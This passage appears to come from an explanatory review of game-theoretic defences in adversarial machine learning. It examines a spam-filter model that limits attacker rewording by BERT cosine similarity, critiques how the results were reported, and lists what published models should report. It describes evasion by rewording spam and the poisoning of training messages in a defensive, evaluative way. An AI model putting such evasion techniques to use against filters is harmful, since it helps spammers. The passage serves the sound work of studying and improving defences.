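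The classifier has weights $w$, and the attacker changes his original messages $X^0$ into $X$. His loss $f$ is low when the classifier mislabels his messages, and $S(w)$ contains the attacks that minimize $f$ while staying similar enough to the originals. $F$ is the classifier's loss on ordinary and altered messages together. If $S(w)$ contains several attacks, the model assumes he chooses the one with the highest $F$, as in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

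To measure similarity, they use the language model BERT to turn each message into a vector (a list of numbers) and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In their example, a spam email warns that an account "has been compromised". A version that says the account "is in danger" has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of random letters has a similarity of 0.735.

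According to the losses they report, the classifier gives the reworded email a 42% chance of being legitimate and the random letters 64%. An unrestricted attacker would therefore send the random letters, which are useless to a real spammer. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 prevents this. (Benfield and colleagues say that the reworded email gets past the filter, but with the usual cutoff of 50% it would not.)

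The limit on cosine similarity restricts a vector's direction but not its length. If any permitted direction looks legitimate to the classifier, a longer vector in that direction always looks slightly more legitimate, so the attacker has no best attack. In practice the computation stops at some finite length, but a defender who uses this model should also limit the length.

In the experiments, the attacker controlled between one and ten of the 2,000 training messages. The formula in the paper's appendix gives the average loss on these few messages the same weight as the average loss on all the others. This is like assuming that half of all mail is an attack, a pessimistic assumption that the similarity limit can't correct.

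Benfield and colleagues tried similarity limits of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, each from 100 random starting points. The loosest limit, 0.9, consistently gave the lowest median score and a wider spread of results. They published the scores as graphs, with a table of how far the medians were from the ordinary classifier's scores. These distances were 0.0203, 0.0196 and 0.0137, from the loosest limit to the tightest. If they are Euclidean distances over the yearly scores, the median under the loosest limit was at most 0.034 below the median under the tightest one in any year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the real difference was probably smaller. The distances also vary randomly between sets of runs. A second set with the tightest limit and the same number of altered messages gave 0.0147 instead of 0.0137.

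The similarity limit mainly made results vary less between starting points. The best scores were only a little higher than those of an earlier model without the limit, but the variation was much smaller. Without the limit, the defender had to train many times to find a good classifier, and would have needed later mail to tell which one was good.

Benfield and colleagues suggest setting the limit from pairs of original and altered messages, if the defender has any. Few defenders have the earlier drafts of a spam email, so most will have to test several limits on later data. It also helps to read a sample of the simulated attacks and check whether they would be useful to a real attacker.

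### What to report

A published game model should include:

- The attacks used, with their strength, the attacker's access to the classifier and any surrogate he trained, together with results for at least one attack left out of the model.
- The full payoff table with error bars. An error rate of 30% measured on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of about 0.9 percentage points, so a difference of 0.35 points, like the one behind the CIFAR-10 equilibrium, may be noise. The table should also cover each classifier on its own, since a single network was more accurate than the mixes of Quadri and of Dasgupta and colleagues.
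- The prior, where it came from, and the range of priors over which the recommended strategy stays best.
- The order of moves, including whether the attacker sees the defender's probabilities, each random draw or neither, and how he breaks ties.
- Tests with attackers who have adapted to the finished defence, since fixed attacks can make a weak defence look nearly perfect, as they did in Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' experiments.
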